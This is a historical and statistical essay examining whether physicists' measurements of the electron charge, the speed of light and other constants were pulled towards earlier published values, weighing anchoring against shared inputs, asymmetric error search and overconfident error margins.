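G. Kellström's value of 4.818 is almost exactly what Millikan's drops give with the highest of the new viscosities. Kellström called his paper *Viscosity of Air and the Electronic Charge*, so he probably recalculated Millikan's result with a new viscosity instead of timing new drops. If so, SciPython's "Oil-drop" label is correct about the method but makes the value look more independent of Millikan's than it was.

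NIST says that in the late 1930s physicists traced the discrepancy to Millikan's value for the viscosity of air. It says he had relied almost entirely on one student's measurement, which contained a subtle experimental error. This explanation applies only to the 1917 determination. When physicists reworked his data with a correct viscosity, the result agreed with the indirect value from the Faraday and Avogadro constants, which NIST gives as 4.8021 ± 0.0009.

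By then, anyone measuring the viscosity could also have had a target value, because a viscosity of about 1,832 would raise Millikan's charge from 4.774 to the X-ray value of 4.805. A physicist who knew this could have stopped looking for faults on reaching that number. The spread of results is some evidence that this didn't happen. The difference between 1,829 and 1,835 changes the charge by half of one per cent, nearly as much as the original error, and Kellström's figure was higher than the one that would have given the best agreement.

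The viscosity of air still limited oil-drop work after the correction. Laby and Hopper used a horizontal electric field, so that a drop fell under its own weight while the field pushed it sideways. They photographed the drop 25 times a second, with exposures of half a thousandth of a second, to record both speeds together. They also used larger drops than earlier experimenters, which reduced the correction for the slip of air past the drop. But they still had to calculate the charge from the drag of the air, so their value depended on the viscosity just as Millikan's did.

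### Creep, step or deference

If Feynman was right about a gradual creep, successive results should have risen by small amounts, whatever method the physicists used. The oil-drop values did not follow this pattern. Millikan's fell from 4.774 to 4.770, Kellström's was 4.818, and Bäcklin and Flemberg's was 4.752. The evaluations did not follow it either. Birge's recommended value was 4.770 in 1929, the composite that Brown quoted in 1935 was slightly lower, and Birge published 4.8029 in 1936.

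That leaves the three X-ray values from 1928 to 1931, which rise from 4.774 to 4.793 to 4.806. The rise ended within three years. Three different numbers in random order will be ascending one time in six, so the run is weak evidence of anything. It also depends on Bäcklin's 1929 value, the only intermediate one. His stated uncertainty was 0.014, so his result was well within one uncertainty of the modern value and only 1.3 uncertainties from Millikan's. An unbiased physicist with fairly rough apparatus could easily have obtained it.

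The record fits a step much better, and the step occurs where physicists changed method. From 1929 onwards, every X-ray measurement in the table lies within one stated uncertainty of the modern value. Von Friesen's electron-diffraction value is 1.4 uncertainties too low, which is not unusual. The oil-drop values stayed low until physicists revised their value for the viscosity of air. This pattern could have arisen without physicists favouring Millikan's number.

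Wadlund's value is the exception. He used the X-ray method, which should not have shared Millikan's error, but his result matched Millikan's to four figures. It was 4.2 stated uncertainties below the modern value. If the stated uncertainty was one standard deviation and the experiment had no undetected systematic error, the chance of a result that far off was roughly 1 in 40,000. Either he missed a systematic error or something drew his result towards the value accepted at the time.

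Anchoring could plausibly explain Wadlund's result, but an ordinary experimental error is just as believable. Wadlund's paper was about X-ray wavelengths, which physicists had already tabulated from crystal measurements. Those tabulated values relied on a calculated crystal spacing, and so on an electron charge close to Millikan's. An experimenter who checked the grating more carefully whenever its wavelengths disagreed with the crystal ones could therefore have been drawn to Millikan's charge without thinking about it. But the method was new in 1928, and a wavelength only 0.2 per cent too short is enough to produce Wadlund's result.

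The exact match with Millikan's number adds little to the case. Even if Wadlund's results had been centred on 4.774, with a scatter of 0.007 a given result would round to exactly 4.774 only about 6 per cent of the time, so some of the agreement must be luck either way. SciPython reaches a similar view of the whole series. Leaving aside Birge's review and the oil-drop work, it finds that only two experiments look tied to Millikan's low value, and the error margin of one of them includes the modern value.

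Several results count against anchoring. In 1931 Bearden published a charge that exceeded Millikan's by more than ten times Bearden's stated uncertainty. If he looked for reasons to lower it, he did not find enough to bring it into agreement. Bäcklin's results are stronger evidence. In 1935 he published an X-ray value of 4.805, and the following year he and Flemberg published an oil-drop value of 4.752, which was below Millikan's and far below the X-ray value. A viscosity error as large as Millikan's would explain only a little over half the shortfall from the X-ray value. Bäcklin and Flemberg did not keep adjusting their work until it matched either earlier value.

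A third reading is that Millikan's reputation influenced the acceptance of results rather than their measurement. Bearden had a nearly correct value in 1931, but Brown still treated the matter as undecided in 1935, and Birge did not adopt the higher value in his evaluation until 1936. In his 1930 review, Millikan concluded that the 1917 values of his constants needed only the unit corrections. Robinson's remark about Millikan's authority also fits this reading, and Robinson was following the subject at the time.

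It is harder to say how much of that delay was unjustified. In 1931 the standard rule for combining measurements, applied to Millikan's 4.770 ± 0.005 and Bearden's 4.806 ± 0.003, would have given about 4.796. On that basis, keeping 4.770 gave the older result too much weight. But the two results differed by six times their combined margin, so at least one margin was wrong, and averaging would have hidden the problem. The oil-drop method was direct and had been in use for twenty years, while the X-ray method was new and depended on an assumption about crystals that Zwicky had given physicists reason to doubt.

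Raising the electron charge, *e*, by 0.7 per cent also lowered the Avogadro constant by the same proportion and disturbed the agreement between *e*, the electron's mass and Planck's constant, *h*, which relates the energy of light to its frequency. Bailey (1941) set out to measure the ratio of *h* to *e* because a "troublesome discrepancy" among these three constants had existed since 1935. A physicist who hesitated to accept the higher charge in the early 1930s may have been deferring to Millikan or waiting for these difficulties to be settled. Most likely both played a part, and a delay of about five years is not long for a problem of this kind.

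Physicists in these years could also have been drawn towards a second number. Arthur Eddington had argued that *hc*/2π*e*² (where *c* is the speed of light) must be a whole number, at first 136 and later 137. Bäcklin called his 1929 paper *Eddington's Hypothesis and the Electronic Charge*. Millikan thought it highly improbable that the combination was a whole number, and his own constants make it 137.3. In a review of the constants, *Om värdena på c, e/m, e och h*, von Friesen (1936) recommended a charge of 4.800 ± 0.005, calculated 136.9 for the combination, and observed that this agreed with Eddington's 137 within the limits of error. Von Friesen submitted a paper on the constants to the Royal Society, and Eddington refereed it. *Referee's report by Arthur Stanley Eddington* (1937) recommended publication and referred to the need for a new survey. I can't be sure from such a sequence whether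 a value moved away from Millikan's because his result had less influence or because physicists were drawn towards Eddington's number.

A more basic limitation of a list of published values is that it leaves out results that were never published. Feynman said that physicists eliminated results that were too far from Millikan's. If an experimenter in the 1920s got 4.80, blamed the apparatus and gave up, the only trace in the list would be a gap like the one between 1917 and 1928. That gap may also mean only that nobody thought they could do better than Millikan. We would need evidence such as laboratory notebooks or letters to decide between these explanations, just as it took Millikan's notebooks to settle whether he had left out drops.

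Feynman was therefore right that Millikan's value was too low because of the viscosity Millikan used, and that physicists later settled on a higher number, but he was wrong that the number rose gradually. His explanation may be true of Wadlund, and of physicists who never published their results, but the published measurements give it little support.

The closest the record comes to a series of small steps in one direction is a decline: Bearden's 4.806 in 1931, his 4.8036 in 1935, Birge's 4.8029 in 1936, Dunnington's 4.8025 in 1939, and DuMond and Cohen's 4.80223 in 1951. The values fell past the modern one and continued downwards. The later ones are evaluations that drew on overlapping sets of measurements, so they would have stayed close together even without anchoring. But the stated uncertainty shrank much faster than the error. DuMond and Cohen's value was only 0.02 per cent too low,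 far better than Millikan's, but this error was 14 times the stated uncertainty.

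## The speed of light and other constants that clustered and then jumped

The speed of light is a better example of a bandwagon effect than the electron charge. Physicists had a nearly correct value in the late 1920s, but in the 1930s they replaced it with a worse one, and several new measurements agreed with the worse value. After the Second World War, the accepted value jumped back towards the earlier one.

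The errors in the old results are easy to calculate, because in 1983 metrologists fixed the speed of light at exactly 299,792.458 kilometres per second, and they now define the metre by it. In *Uncertainty*, Beauchemin and Staley (2026) trace the figure to a 1972 measurement with a stated uncertainty of about 1 metre per second.

### A good value in 1929

Raymond Birge of Berkeley, whose evaluations of the electron charge appeared in the last section, began reviewing the constants because physicists were using inconsistent values. Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, reconstructs how he chose a speed of light in 1929. Birge considered three measurements:

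- Albert Michelson bounced light off a rotating mirror to a fixed mirror about 35 kilometres away and back. The rotating mirror turned a little while the light was travelling, so the returning beam came off it at a different angle, which gave the travel time. His result was 299,796 ± 4 km/s.
- Edward Rosa and Noah Dorsey measured an electric charge in two systems of units whose ratio equals the speed of light. Birge put their result at 299,790 ± 10 km/s.
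- Jean Mercier measured the frequency and wavelength of electrical waves on a pair of copper wires, and got 299,700 ± 30 km/s.

Birge left out Mercier's value because he thought the theory of the wires was uncertain, so the error might be much larger than Mercier's margin. He added that "according to Michelson's result" it was. He was therefore judging one measurement partly by its disagreement with another. His suspicion seems to have been sound. Aslakson, in *The Velocity of Light*, quotes a later assessment by the British physicist Louis Essen, who gave Mercier's result as 299,782 ± 30 after corrections for the wires and the air.

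In a 1953 letter, Dorsey told Aslakson that he and Rosa had privately believed their result accurate to about 1 part in 30,000. When they published, they left the value alone but claimed an accuracy of only 1 part in 10,000, because other physicists thought such work could hardly be good to 1 part in 1,000.

Birge adopted Michelson's 299,796 ± 4. It was 3.5 km/s too high, which is within the margin.

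### The fall to 299,776

Michelson began a more ambitious measurement in California in 1929 and died early in the work. His collaborators Pease and Pearson collected almost 3,000 readings over two years and published a speed of 299,774 km/s in 1935. Their result departed from the accepted value and was 22 km/s lower than Michelson's earlier one.

The next three measurements, two by W. C. Anderson and one by Hüttel, used a Kerr cell, an electrically controlled shutter with no moving parts. The cell makes a beam of light brighten and dim millions of times a second. The experimenter sends the light along two paths of different lengths and compares when it brightens at the end of each.

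The values in the table are in kilometres per second and come from Aslakson's review and from Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*. The last column gives the difference from the modern value.

| Year | Authors | Method | Value | Stated uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | Michelson | Rotating mirror | 299,798 | 4 | +5.5 |
| 1928 | Karolus and Mittelstaedt | Kerr cell | 299,786 | 30 | −6.5 |
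| 1929 | Birge | Evaluation | 299,796 | 4 | +3.5 |
| 1934 | Birge | Evaluation | 299,776 | 4 | −16.5 |
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | Rotating mirror | 299,774 | 11 | −18.5 |
| 1937 | Anderson | Kerr cell | 299,771 | 15 | −21.5 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | Kerr cell | 299,771 | 10 | −21.5 |
| 1941 | Anderson | Kerr cell | 299,776 | 14 | −16.5 |
| 1941 | Birge | Evaluation | 299,776 | 4 | −16.5 |
| 1944 | Dorsey | Evaluation | 299,773 | 14 | −19.5 |
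| 1947 | Essen | Cavity | 299,793 | 9 | +0.5 |
| 1949 | Bergstrand | Kerr cell, new design | 299,796 | 2 | +3.5 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | Radar | 299,792.4 | 2.4 | −0.1 |
| 1950 | Essen | Cavity | 299,792.5 | 1 to 3 | 0.0 |
| 1950 | Bol | Cavity | 299,789.3 | 0.4 | −3.2 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | Kerr cell, new design | 299,792.7 | 0.25 | +0.2 |

Older results were higher still, with four measurements between 1879 and 1902 averaging 299,875 km/s. Published values had therefore been falling for sixty years, and some people proposed that light was slowing down or that its speed rose and fell in a cycle. Birge argued against the cycle in *The Velocity of Light*, a 1934 note to *Nature*. According to Isaac, the note already recommended 299,776 ± 4, based partly on preliminary readings from Pease and Pearson. Anderson and Hüttel therefore had a target value in print before they published.

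In 1941 Birge reviewed the measurements again and arrived at the same figure with the same margin of error. Bokulich and Bocchi, in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, describe how he looked for mistakes in Michelson's 1926 result, which now disagreed with the newer ones. He even considered whether movements of the ground had changed the length of Michelson's baseline. He found a mistake in the correction for air. Michelson had timed flashes of light, which travel through air slightly more slowly than the individual waves in them, but he had corrected for the speed of the waves. Birge fixed this even though it raised Michelson's value by 2 km/s, moving it further from the newer results.

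Birge then averaged eight results with the standard weighting. Michelson's value cannot have kept its margin of ± 4 in this average, because the measurements in the table up to 1941 would then give at least 299,787. Birge must have decided that Michelson's result was much less certain than he had thought in 1929.

Birge also narrowed the margin on the Pease and Pearson value from 11 to 6. Their readings had a sharp peak and long tails. He treated the readings in the peak as good and those in the tails as spoilt by unknown faults, and took his margin from the good ones. Using the standard deviation of all the readings, 13.3, would have put the modern value about 1.4 standard deviations away instead of 3.

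### The radar engineers' discrepancy

Essen had claimed as early as 1943 that the accepted speed was too low. He used a cavity resonator, a hollow metal cylinder in which microwaves of certain frequencies build up strongly. He calculated the wavelength from the cylinder's dimensions and multiplied it by the frequency to get the speed. He could measure the cylinder with standard gauges. He could also pump out the air so that he didn't have to correct for it, but he did have to correct for the effect of the metal walls.

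Military radar also gave reason to suspect the accepted speed of light. Bombing systems such as the British Oboe and the American Shoran found an aircraft's distance from a ground station by timing a radio pulse and multiplying by the speed of light. If the speed used is too low by 16.5 km/s, or 1 part in 18,000, every distance comes out too short by the same proportion, about 9 metres in 100 miles. While adapting Shoran for surveying, Carl Aslakson found a discrepancy that grew in proportion to distance. This pointed to a wrong speed, because an uncorrected delay in the equipment would have produced the same error at every distance.

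Aslakson explains why people in his position were slow to say so. They knew the speed of light in a vacuum, but their pulses travelled through air, and hardly anyone had studied how the atmosphere changes the speed of radio waves or bends their path. The engineers had worked out their own correction equations. Dry air at sea level slows radio waves by about 80 km/s, according to the formula that geodesists later adopted, so an error of a fifth in an engineer's correction could have produced the whole discrepancy.

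The engineers also lacked a trustworthy length to compare with. They relied on distances that surveyors had calculated by triangulation, which people commonly took to be accurate to 1 part in 25,000, or 6.4 metres in 100 miles. A disagreement of 9 metres looks unremarkable next to that. Surveyors later concluded that the error in their distances was about 0.8 metres in 100 miles, much smaller than the specification implied.

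A radar engineer therefore had good reason to doubt his own work first. There were two likely sources of error in it, and specialists had measured the accepted speed. But every engineer who found the discrepancy would have reasoned the same way and checked the same two sources, and none of them would have added to the evidence against the accepted value until somebody published.

The first two radar values did little on their own to change anyone's mind. In 1947, British teams published 299,786 ± 50 km/s from a system called G-H and 299,782 ± 25 km/s from one called Oboe. Both ranges include Birge's figure, and Aslakson writes that the teams meant only to indicate that it was too low.

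### How large the jump was

Birge's 1941 value was 16.5 km/s too low, or 4.1 times his stated uncertainty. Isaac calls this four standard deviations. If the stated uncertainty were a standard deviation, an unbiased measurement would miss by that much only about once in 25,000 tries. But Grégis points out that Birge stated probable errors in 1929, and Bokulich and Bocchi describe the weights in his 1941 average in the same terms. A standard deviation is 1.48 probable errors, so the miss was about 2.8 standard deviations, which has a chance of roughly 1 in 180. That is still bad for a recommended value, but it weakens the argument that ordinary error cannot explain the case. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) found that physicists had a consistent bias towards setting their error margins too narrow.

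Dorsey's 1944 evaluation shows that a better judgement was possible with the same measurements. His value was further from the modern one than Birge's, but the difference was 1.4 times his margin of error of 14 km/s. Aslakson notes that physicists nevertheless quoted Birge's figure more often.

Isaac credits the correction mainly to precision, since Aslakson's and Bergstrand's results had smaller margins than earlier ones. This fits some of the figures, as Essen's 1947 value was only 1.7 combined margins from Birge's, while Aslakson's was 3.5 and Bergstrand's 4.5. But once the new margins were smaller than Birge's ± 4, further precision could hardly increase the number of combined margins between the values, and Bergstrand's much more precise 1950 value was 4.2 away. Aslakson instead says physicists accepted the change only because laboratory work and long-distance radio measurements, which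 had quite different sources of error, agreed with each other. Precision helped by making that agreement a stricter test.

Acceptance took a few more years. *Speed of Light*, a newspaper report of October 1950, carried an announcement by Britain's National Physical Laboratory that the accepted figure of 186,271 miles a second (the Pease and Pearson value) was wrong by 11. A survey published in January 1951 still recommended a value between the old group and the new one. In their 1953 adjustment of the constants, DuMond and Cohen left out everything before Aslakson's result, and in 1957 an international body adopted 299,792.5 ± 0.4 km/s.

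### "Then he stops!"

Birge tried to explain the episode in a 1957 paper, *A survey of the systematic evaluation of the universal physical constants*. He wrote that a precise experiment begins with many instrumental faults that put its result far from the accepted value. The investigator looks for these faults "until he gets a result close to the accepted value. Then he stops!"

Isaac treats this as Birge's own conclusion. Bokulich and Bocchi, who quote the same page, report that Birge was recounting a conversation in which his Berkeley colleague Ernest Lawrence offered the explanation from his own experience. Lawrence, a Nobel prize-winning experimentalist, had measured Planck's constant in 1926. The remark describes asymmetric error search with a better example than the one Feynman gave the Caltech graduates seventeen years later.

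Birge had two reasons for thinking that it applied to the speed of light. The eight results in his 1941 average agreed with one another about twice as well as their probable errors implied. They also came from six investigators using four methods, and he did not expect such different experiments to have errors of similar size in the same direction. This second point is a little too strong, because Michelson's corrected value was 5.5 km/s too high. But the first is striking because, according to Youden's *Systematic errors in physical constants*, the gap between two laboratories' values was almost always a large multiple of the error either had estimated.

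Shared equipment could explain part of the cluster. Anderson measured twice by the same method over the same distance, so his two results are hardly independent, and Hüttel used a similar method. Aslakson identifies a weakness in the prewar Kerr-cell designs. The experimenter took readings at the peak of a varying voltage, and the exact moment of the peak is hard to determine. Erik Bergstrand changed the design so that two opposing voltages cancelled at a sharply defined point, and his results came out higher. A fault in the older design might have lowered all three values, though Aslakson does not say that it would push them in one direction.

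The correction for air also accounts for some of the agreement. Anderson originally published 299,764 km/s and Hüttel 299,768, but both had made a mistake like Michelson's, and correcting it brought both results to 299,771. As published, the four results from 1935 to 1941 ran from 299,764 to 299,776, so they agreed less closely than the table suggests. The claim that Anderson and Hüttel stopped searching when they reached the accepted value must be tested against the numbers they had at the time, which were 12 and 8 km/s below it.

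Neither explanation covers Pease and Pearson, whose rotating mirror had no Kerr cell. Time's *Science* contrasted Michelson's crew, who aimed their beams by eye, with a new apparatus at Harvard that used a photoelectric cell for the timing. An automatic detector removes one opportunity for bias, but the physicist still decides when to stop looking for faults. Aslakson quotes a 1957 textbook that called the agreement between Anderson and the Michelson team "apparently fortuitous". Chance, a shared weakness in the Kerr-cell work and anchoring could each have contributed, but the published papers do not show how much each did. The first result in the cluster broke with the accepted value, so anchoring can have affected at most the other three measurements, which came from two experimenters.

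Isaac's title refers to a story that metrologists tell about such agreement. A retired sea captain in Zanzibar fires a gun at noon by his watch, which he sets by the clock in a watchmaker's window, and the watchmaker sets his clocks by the gun. The gun and the clocks always agree, even when both are wrong. Measurements of the speed of light are less circular because each one includes readings from an apparatus, but adjusting them towards earlier values has a milder form of the same effect.

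The values after the war clustered just as closely. John O'Keefe suggested in 1951 that such agreement might reflect "the human unwillingness to fly in the face of constituted authority". Aslakson thought there might be much truth in this. He found the agreement among modern values disturbing and suspected that people had held back some results that agreed less well. His own 1951 radar value, 299,794.2 ± 1, had stood out from the rest.

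This time the measurements clustered around the correct value. Bergstrand's 1951 value of 299,793.1 km/s was slightly high, and correcting small errors he found later brought it down towards the others. Bol's cavity result was 3 km/s low, and physicists suggested that silver sulphide tarnish on the cavity walls was the cause. Essen had measured at more frequencies than he needed, which let him detect and correct for such an effect, while Bol had used only two. In both cases physicists looked harder for errors in the results that disagreed, and this moved the evidence towards the truth. Such uneven scrutiny does harm mainly when the expected value is wrong, which nobody can know at the time.

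### Einstein, de Haas and Barnett

Early work on magnetism provides a clearer case of a physicist changing his result. The electron's gyromagnetic ratio, *g*, is the ratio of its magnetism to its angular momentum, in units where an orbiting charge has a value of 1. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas hung an iron cylinder in a coil and measured how it turned when they changed its magnetisation. They expected 1 from their model of the electrons in iron, and in 1915 they reported 1.02 ± 0.10. The correct value is about 2, so their result was off by almost ten times its stated uncertainty.

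Samuel Barnett was working on the reverse effect, in which spinning a piece of iron magnetises it. Jeng reports that two sets of Barnett's experiments gave 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing of Einstein and de Haas's result, Barnett repeated the work, reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4, and said that 1.0 was within his margin of error. Other groups later got values closer to 2. De Haas made three more measurements in 1915 and 1923 and got 1.2, 1.11 and 1.55.

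The historian Peter Galison suggests that Einstein and de Haas corrected the faults that raised their value and left those that lowered it. Jeng describes this as speculation, but it would explain how two careful physicists obtained a value half the correct one, with a 10 per cent margin of error. A fault in equipment that de Haas used repeatedly could also have kept his later values low.

Shared equipment is a poor explanation for Barnett's change. His method differed from Einstein and de Haas's, and he had already obtained roughly the right answer with it. He had good reason to check his work after his result conflicted with Einstein's, and a legitimate correction could have lowered it. But his value fell by at least 0.6, twice the difference between his first two results, towards the published value and away from the correct one. No other case in this section has results from the same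 experimenter before and after such a conflict, so this is the best evidence here for anchoring, although it concerns one man and his motive is inferred from the timing.

### Kaons and the tables of particle properties

Allan Franklin's 1984 article *Forging, cooking, trimming, and riding on the bandwagon* gives a more recent example of a bandwagon effect. Physicists once expected the laws of nature to stay the same if every particle were swapped for its antiparticle and left for right. This symmetry is called CP, and a particle called the neutral kaon violates it. The parameter |η₊₋| measures the violation by comparing how readily the long-lived and short-lived kaons decay into two charged pions. Exact CP symmetry would forbid this decay for the long-lived kaon.

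Franklin plotted the measurements in order of publication and found that those made before 1973 differed systematically from those made afterwards. Isaac, citing a later work by Franklin, puts the discrepancy at eight standard deviations, about twice the figure he gives for the speed of light.

The graph alone does not establish bias, although Jeng thinks it does and regards only the mechanism as unclear. To obtain |η₊₋| from counts of decays, experimenters generally need other quantities, such as the lifetimes of the two kaons, which they may take from earlier work. If several groups used the same wrong lifetime, or made the same inadequate correction, their results would shift together, as the oil-drop values did because of the figure used for the viscosity of air. A graph of results by date looks the same whether the experimenters shared an input or were drawn towards the same published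 value. To distinguish these explanations, one would have to recalculate the early results with the later inputs and see how much of the gap between early and later results remained.

The Particle Data Group published its 1980 warning about tables of "right" answers, mentioned earlier, alongside graphs of how its averages had changed over the years. Most had moved little, but some had moved a long way. The group recalled an old joke about an experimenter who fights the systematic errors until the answer agrees with previous experiments, and then publishes. The joke is close to what Lawrence had told Birge, and the group thought it contained "a germ of truth".

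The group added that people who compile and average results were presumably not immune either. Birge, for example, rejected Mercier's result partly because it disagreed with Michelson's, later gave Michelson's much less weight when newer results disagreed with it, and separated Pease and Pearson's good readings from their bad ones. He had a defensible reason each time, and his 1941 average exactly matched the figure he had recommended in 1934. His table also gave other physicists a target with a margin of 4 km/s, although the measurements behind it would have supported a margin about three times as wide.

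## Testing the record for anchoring

Physicists and statisticians have used large sets of published measurements to test whether experimenters are drawn towards earlier values. A single cluster of results, such as the prewar speeds of light, can't show whether they are, because anchoring, asymmetric error search, shared inputs and selective publication can all produce clusters. But these causes change values over time in different ways, and some leave other traces.

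### A fixed weight on the last value

In the simplest model of anchoring, each experimenter makes an honest reading and then publishes a mixture of that reading and the previous report:

new report = *w* × previous report + (1 − *w*) × reading.

The readings are right on average, so each report carries over a fraction *w* of the previous error and adds none of its own. If the first published value is wrong by *b*, the *n*th report after it is wrong on average by

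*b* × *w*ⁿ.

Millikan's value for the electron charge was 0.61 per cent too low. If each new report gave the previous published value a weight of 0.8, the next three would be too low by 0.49, 0.39 and 0.31 per cent, and the tenth by 0.07 per cent. Feynman described this gradual creep. Bearden's 1931 result was the third new measurement after Millikan's, so the model predicts a value of 4.788 × 10⁻¹⁰ esu for it. He published 4.806, which is higher by six times his stated uncertainty.

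The model also predicts that reports will agree too well. With a weight of 0.8, they eventually scatter only a third as much as the readings behind them. If the stated uncertainties are those of the readings, the published values will agree three times more closely than those uncertainties imply.

Giving an earlier result a weight of 0.8 can be reasonable. The standard rule for combining measurements assigns exactly that weight when the earlier result's uncertainty is half that of the new reading. The weighting is anchoring only if the earlier result didn't deserve that much trust. But even a deserved weight distorts later averages if the experimenter publishes the combined value as a new measurement.

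Suppose someone takes the plain average of Millikan's value and five later ones. If the five are independent readings, Millikan's value makes up a sixth of the average, which is then too low by 0.10 per cent. If each of the five experimenters instead gave the previous reported value a weight of 0.8 and their own reading a weight of 0.2, Millikan's value also enters the average through theirs. Its total share rises to 61 per cent, and the average is too low by 0.38 per cent. The usual formula would still divide the stated uncertainty by √6, as if the six results were independent.

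### Stopping at the target

In asymmetric error search, by contrast, the experimenter publishes only their own reading, corrected for the faults they have found. For example, an apparatus might have two faults that raise the result, by 0.7 and 0.4 per cent, and two that lower it, by 0.4 and 0.2 per cent. The target value is 0.6 per cent below the true value.

The first result is 0.5 per cent too high, which is 1.1 per cent above the target, so the experimenter starts looking for mistakes. If the first two faults they find are the ones that raise the result, correcting them brings the value down to 0.6 per cent below the truth. This matches the target exactly, so they stop. Both corrections were valid, but the other two faults remain and cause the error. If they find the faults in any other order, their result never matches the target, so they keep looking until they have found all four.

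An experimenter who searched in a random order would stop too early one time in six, but people do not search at random. In a 1932 paper, Frank Dunnington warned that one can look for "those corrections and refinements which shift the results in the desired direction". Klein and Roodman quote this in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* as an early description of the problem. Someone who searches in that way will stop too early much more often.

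The published values then cluster at the target instead of moving gradually away from it. The cluster lasts until somebody builds an apparatus with smaller faults. If all the faults in a new instrument add up to 0.2 per cent, no valid correction can bring its result to a target 0.6 per cent away, so the published value jumps.

Shared inputs can also make results cluster and then jump, without any psychological bias. Bailey (2018), in *Not Normal*, gives an example from LEP, a collider where physicists measured the mass of the Z boson. For the first five years, nobody realised that stray current from an electric railway was flowing through the collider's vacuum pipe and changing its magnetic field. That field determines the energy of the beams, so all the experiments there could have had the same error.

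The table lists evidence that would help distinguish these causes. It also includes two other ways results can agree too well.

| Cause | Values over time | Evidence that would single it out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight on the last value | Gradual creep | The error shrinks by a similar fraction each time, whatever the method |
| Asymmetric error search | Cluster at the target, then a jump | Most of the mistakes left in the work push it towards the target |
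| Shared inputs | Cluster, then a jump | Recalculating old results with the corrected input closes the gap |
| Withheld results | Cluster at the target | Notebooks contain results further away |
| Stated uncertainties too wide | No change | Results agree too well only in relation to their margins |

Recalculating Millikan's results with a better figure for the viscosity of air closed the gap. But when Henrion and Fischhoff wrote about the jump in the kaon parameter |η₊₋|, nobody had found an explanation for it in the experimental procedure.

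### Which mistakes survive

Nichols and Hull made arithmetic mistakes that brought their value for the pressure of light closer to Maxwell's theory, which is consistent with people searching less hard for errors when a result agrees with what they expect. But mistakes survive in many papers, and some will improve the agreement by luck. To show that people search unevenly, someone would have to collect many mistakes and count how often they favour the expected answer.

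According to Jeng, Robert Rosenthal's 1978 review covered 21 psychology studies in which human observers and mechanical devices had recorded the same responses, so that he could identify the observers' errors. The studies included about 140,000 observations by more than 300 people. About two thirds of the errors favoured the observer's hypothesis, compared with the half expected without bias. These observers could see at once which answer each observation supported, whereas a physicist measuring a constant often has to do a long calculation first. After the calculation, though, the physicist also knows which answer the result supports.

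A case from particle physics is more direct. BenZvi's University of Rochester lecture slides, *Measurement and Bias*, describe a group that reported a double peak where others expected the single peak of a particle called the A₂. Later data didn't show the split. Whenever a run lacked the split, the investigators had checked the instrument, found something wrong and thrown the run away. They had not made the same checks on runs that showed it. Since most experiments have something wrong with them, this procedure could produce a double peak from random fluctuations.

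People can also add corrections until their answer matches the published value. Newton's theory of sound should have given a speed 15 per cent too low, because it wrongly assumed that air stays at the same temperature as a sound wave compresses it. Jeng recounts that Newton nevertheless published a figure within 0.1 per cent of the best measurements. He reached it by correcting for water vapour and for the space taken up by the particles of air, using quantities he had no means of knowing. Other scientists recognised the fudge, and the discrepancy remained unexplained for more than a century.

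Millikan later did something similar with cosmic rays. In the 1920s, he and Cameron tested his theory that heavy elements form between the stars. They measured how the rays weakened with depth and fitted the curve by eye as the sum of three exponentials, which gave them six numbers to adjust. The fit agreed precisely with the theory's predictions for oxygen, nitrogen, helium and silicon. Both the theory and the absorption formula they used turned out to be wrong.

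In both cases the investigator closely matched a wrong prediction, so the agreement cannot have come from getting the physics right. This makes the two cases much better evidence than Nichols and Hull's arithmetic that a known answer can shape a result. But Newton and Millikan were defending their own theories, and a physicist who measures a constant after someone else has published a value usually has less at stake.

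### Margins that are too narrow

The best-established finding in this literature is that new values often fall well outside the error margins of earlier ones. Strong anchoring would produce nearly the opposite pattern, with each new value close to the one before it.

In *Enduring Values* (1972), Youden returned to his complaint about laboratories' error estimates. He listed 15 measurements of the astronomical unit, the average distance from the Earth to the Sun. Each value after the first fell outside the range that the previous investigator had given.

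Even if each range had covered only one standard deviation on either side, a new value of equal precision should have fallen inside it about half the time. The chance of 14 misses in a row would have been about 1 in 30,000. The astronomers had therefore greatly underestimated their errors, and they cannot have been keeping their results close to the last published value.

Henrion and Fischhoff measured this overconfidence with a *surprise index*. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) defines it as the share of new results that lie more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old result. If the errors followed a normal distribution, the index would be about 2 per cent. For the physical constants that Henrion and Fischhoff examined, it ranged from about 10 to 40 per cent.

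The expected 2 per cent holds only if the new result's own error is negligible. If the new result is no more precise than the old one, honestly stated margins would give an index of about 10 per cent. The precision of the later values could therefore explain the lower end of the range, but it cannot explain 40 per cent.

Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe a curve that allows for overconfidence. It treats the true standard deviation as larger than the stated one by a factor that varies at random from one result to the next. For physical measurements, it puts about a quarter of results more than two stated standard deviations away, compared with 5 per cent for the bell curve. Because the factor can never be less than 1, the curve cannot represent results that agree too well, and fitting it to a set of measurements would not detect anchoring.

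Overconfidence can also hide anchoring. Suppose the true scatter of a set of readings is twice the stated uncertainty, and a pull towards the target value halves that scatter. The published results will then scatter by exactly the stated amount and look sound. A test that only compares scatter with stated uncertainty can't separate these two faults when both are present.

### Results that agree too well

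One series of measurements that Henrion and Fischhoff examined was an exception to the general overconfidence. Physicists measured the ratio between the US National Bureau of Standards' working standard of electrical resistance and the absolute ohm, which follows from the definitions of the units. The ratio should have been 1 if all the calibrations were correct, so the physicists knew the target value before they began. Their results were closer to 1 than expected from their stated uncertainties. Jeng put the chance of such close agreement at 1 in 200.

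Jeng takes this as a sign that the experimenters biased their measurements or calculations towards the known answer. The contrast with the other constants supports him, since no theory predicted the speed of light. But Henrion and Fischhoff examined several constants, which makes a 1-in-200 result less surprising. Among ten quantities, the chance of at least one such result is about 1 in 20. The physicists who measured the ohm may also have been unusually cautious in estimating their margins of error.

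Gregor Mendel's counts of inherited traits in peas are a more extreme case. The statistician Ronald Fisher calculated that only 3 experiments in 100,000 would come as close to the theoretical ratios as Mendel's did. Jeng reports two explanations that don't require fraud. Mendel may have leant towards the expected ratio when a pea was hard to classify, or he may have kept a running count and stopped counting when the ratio looked right.

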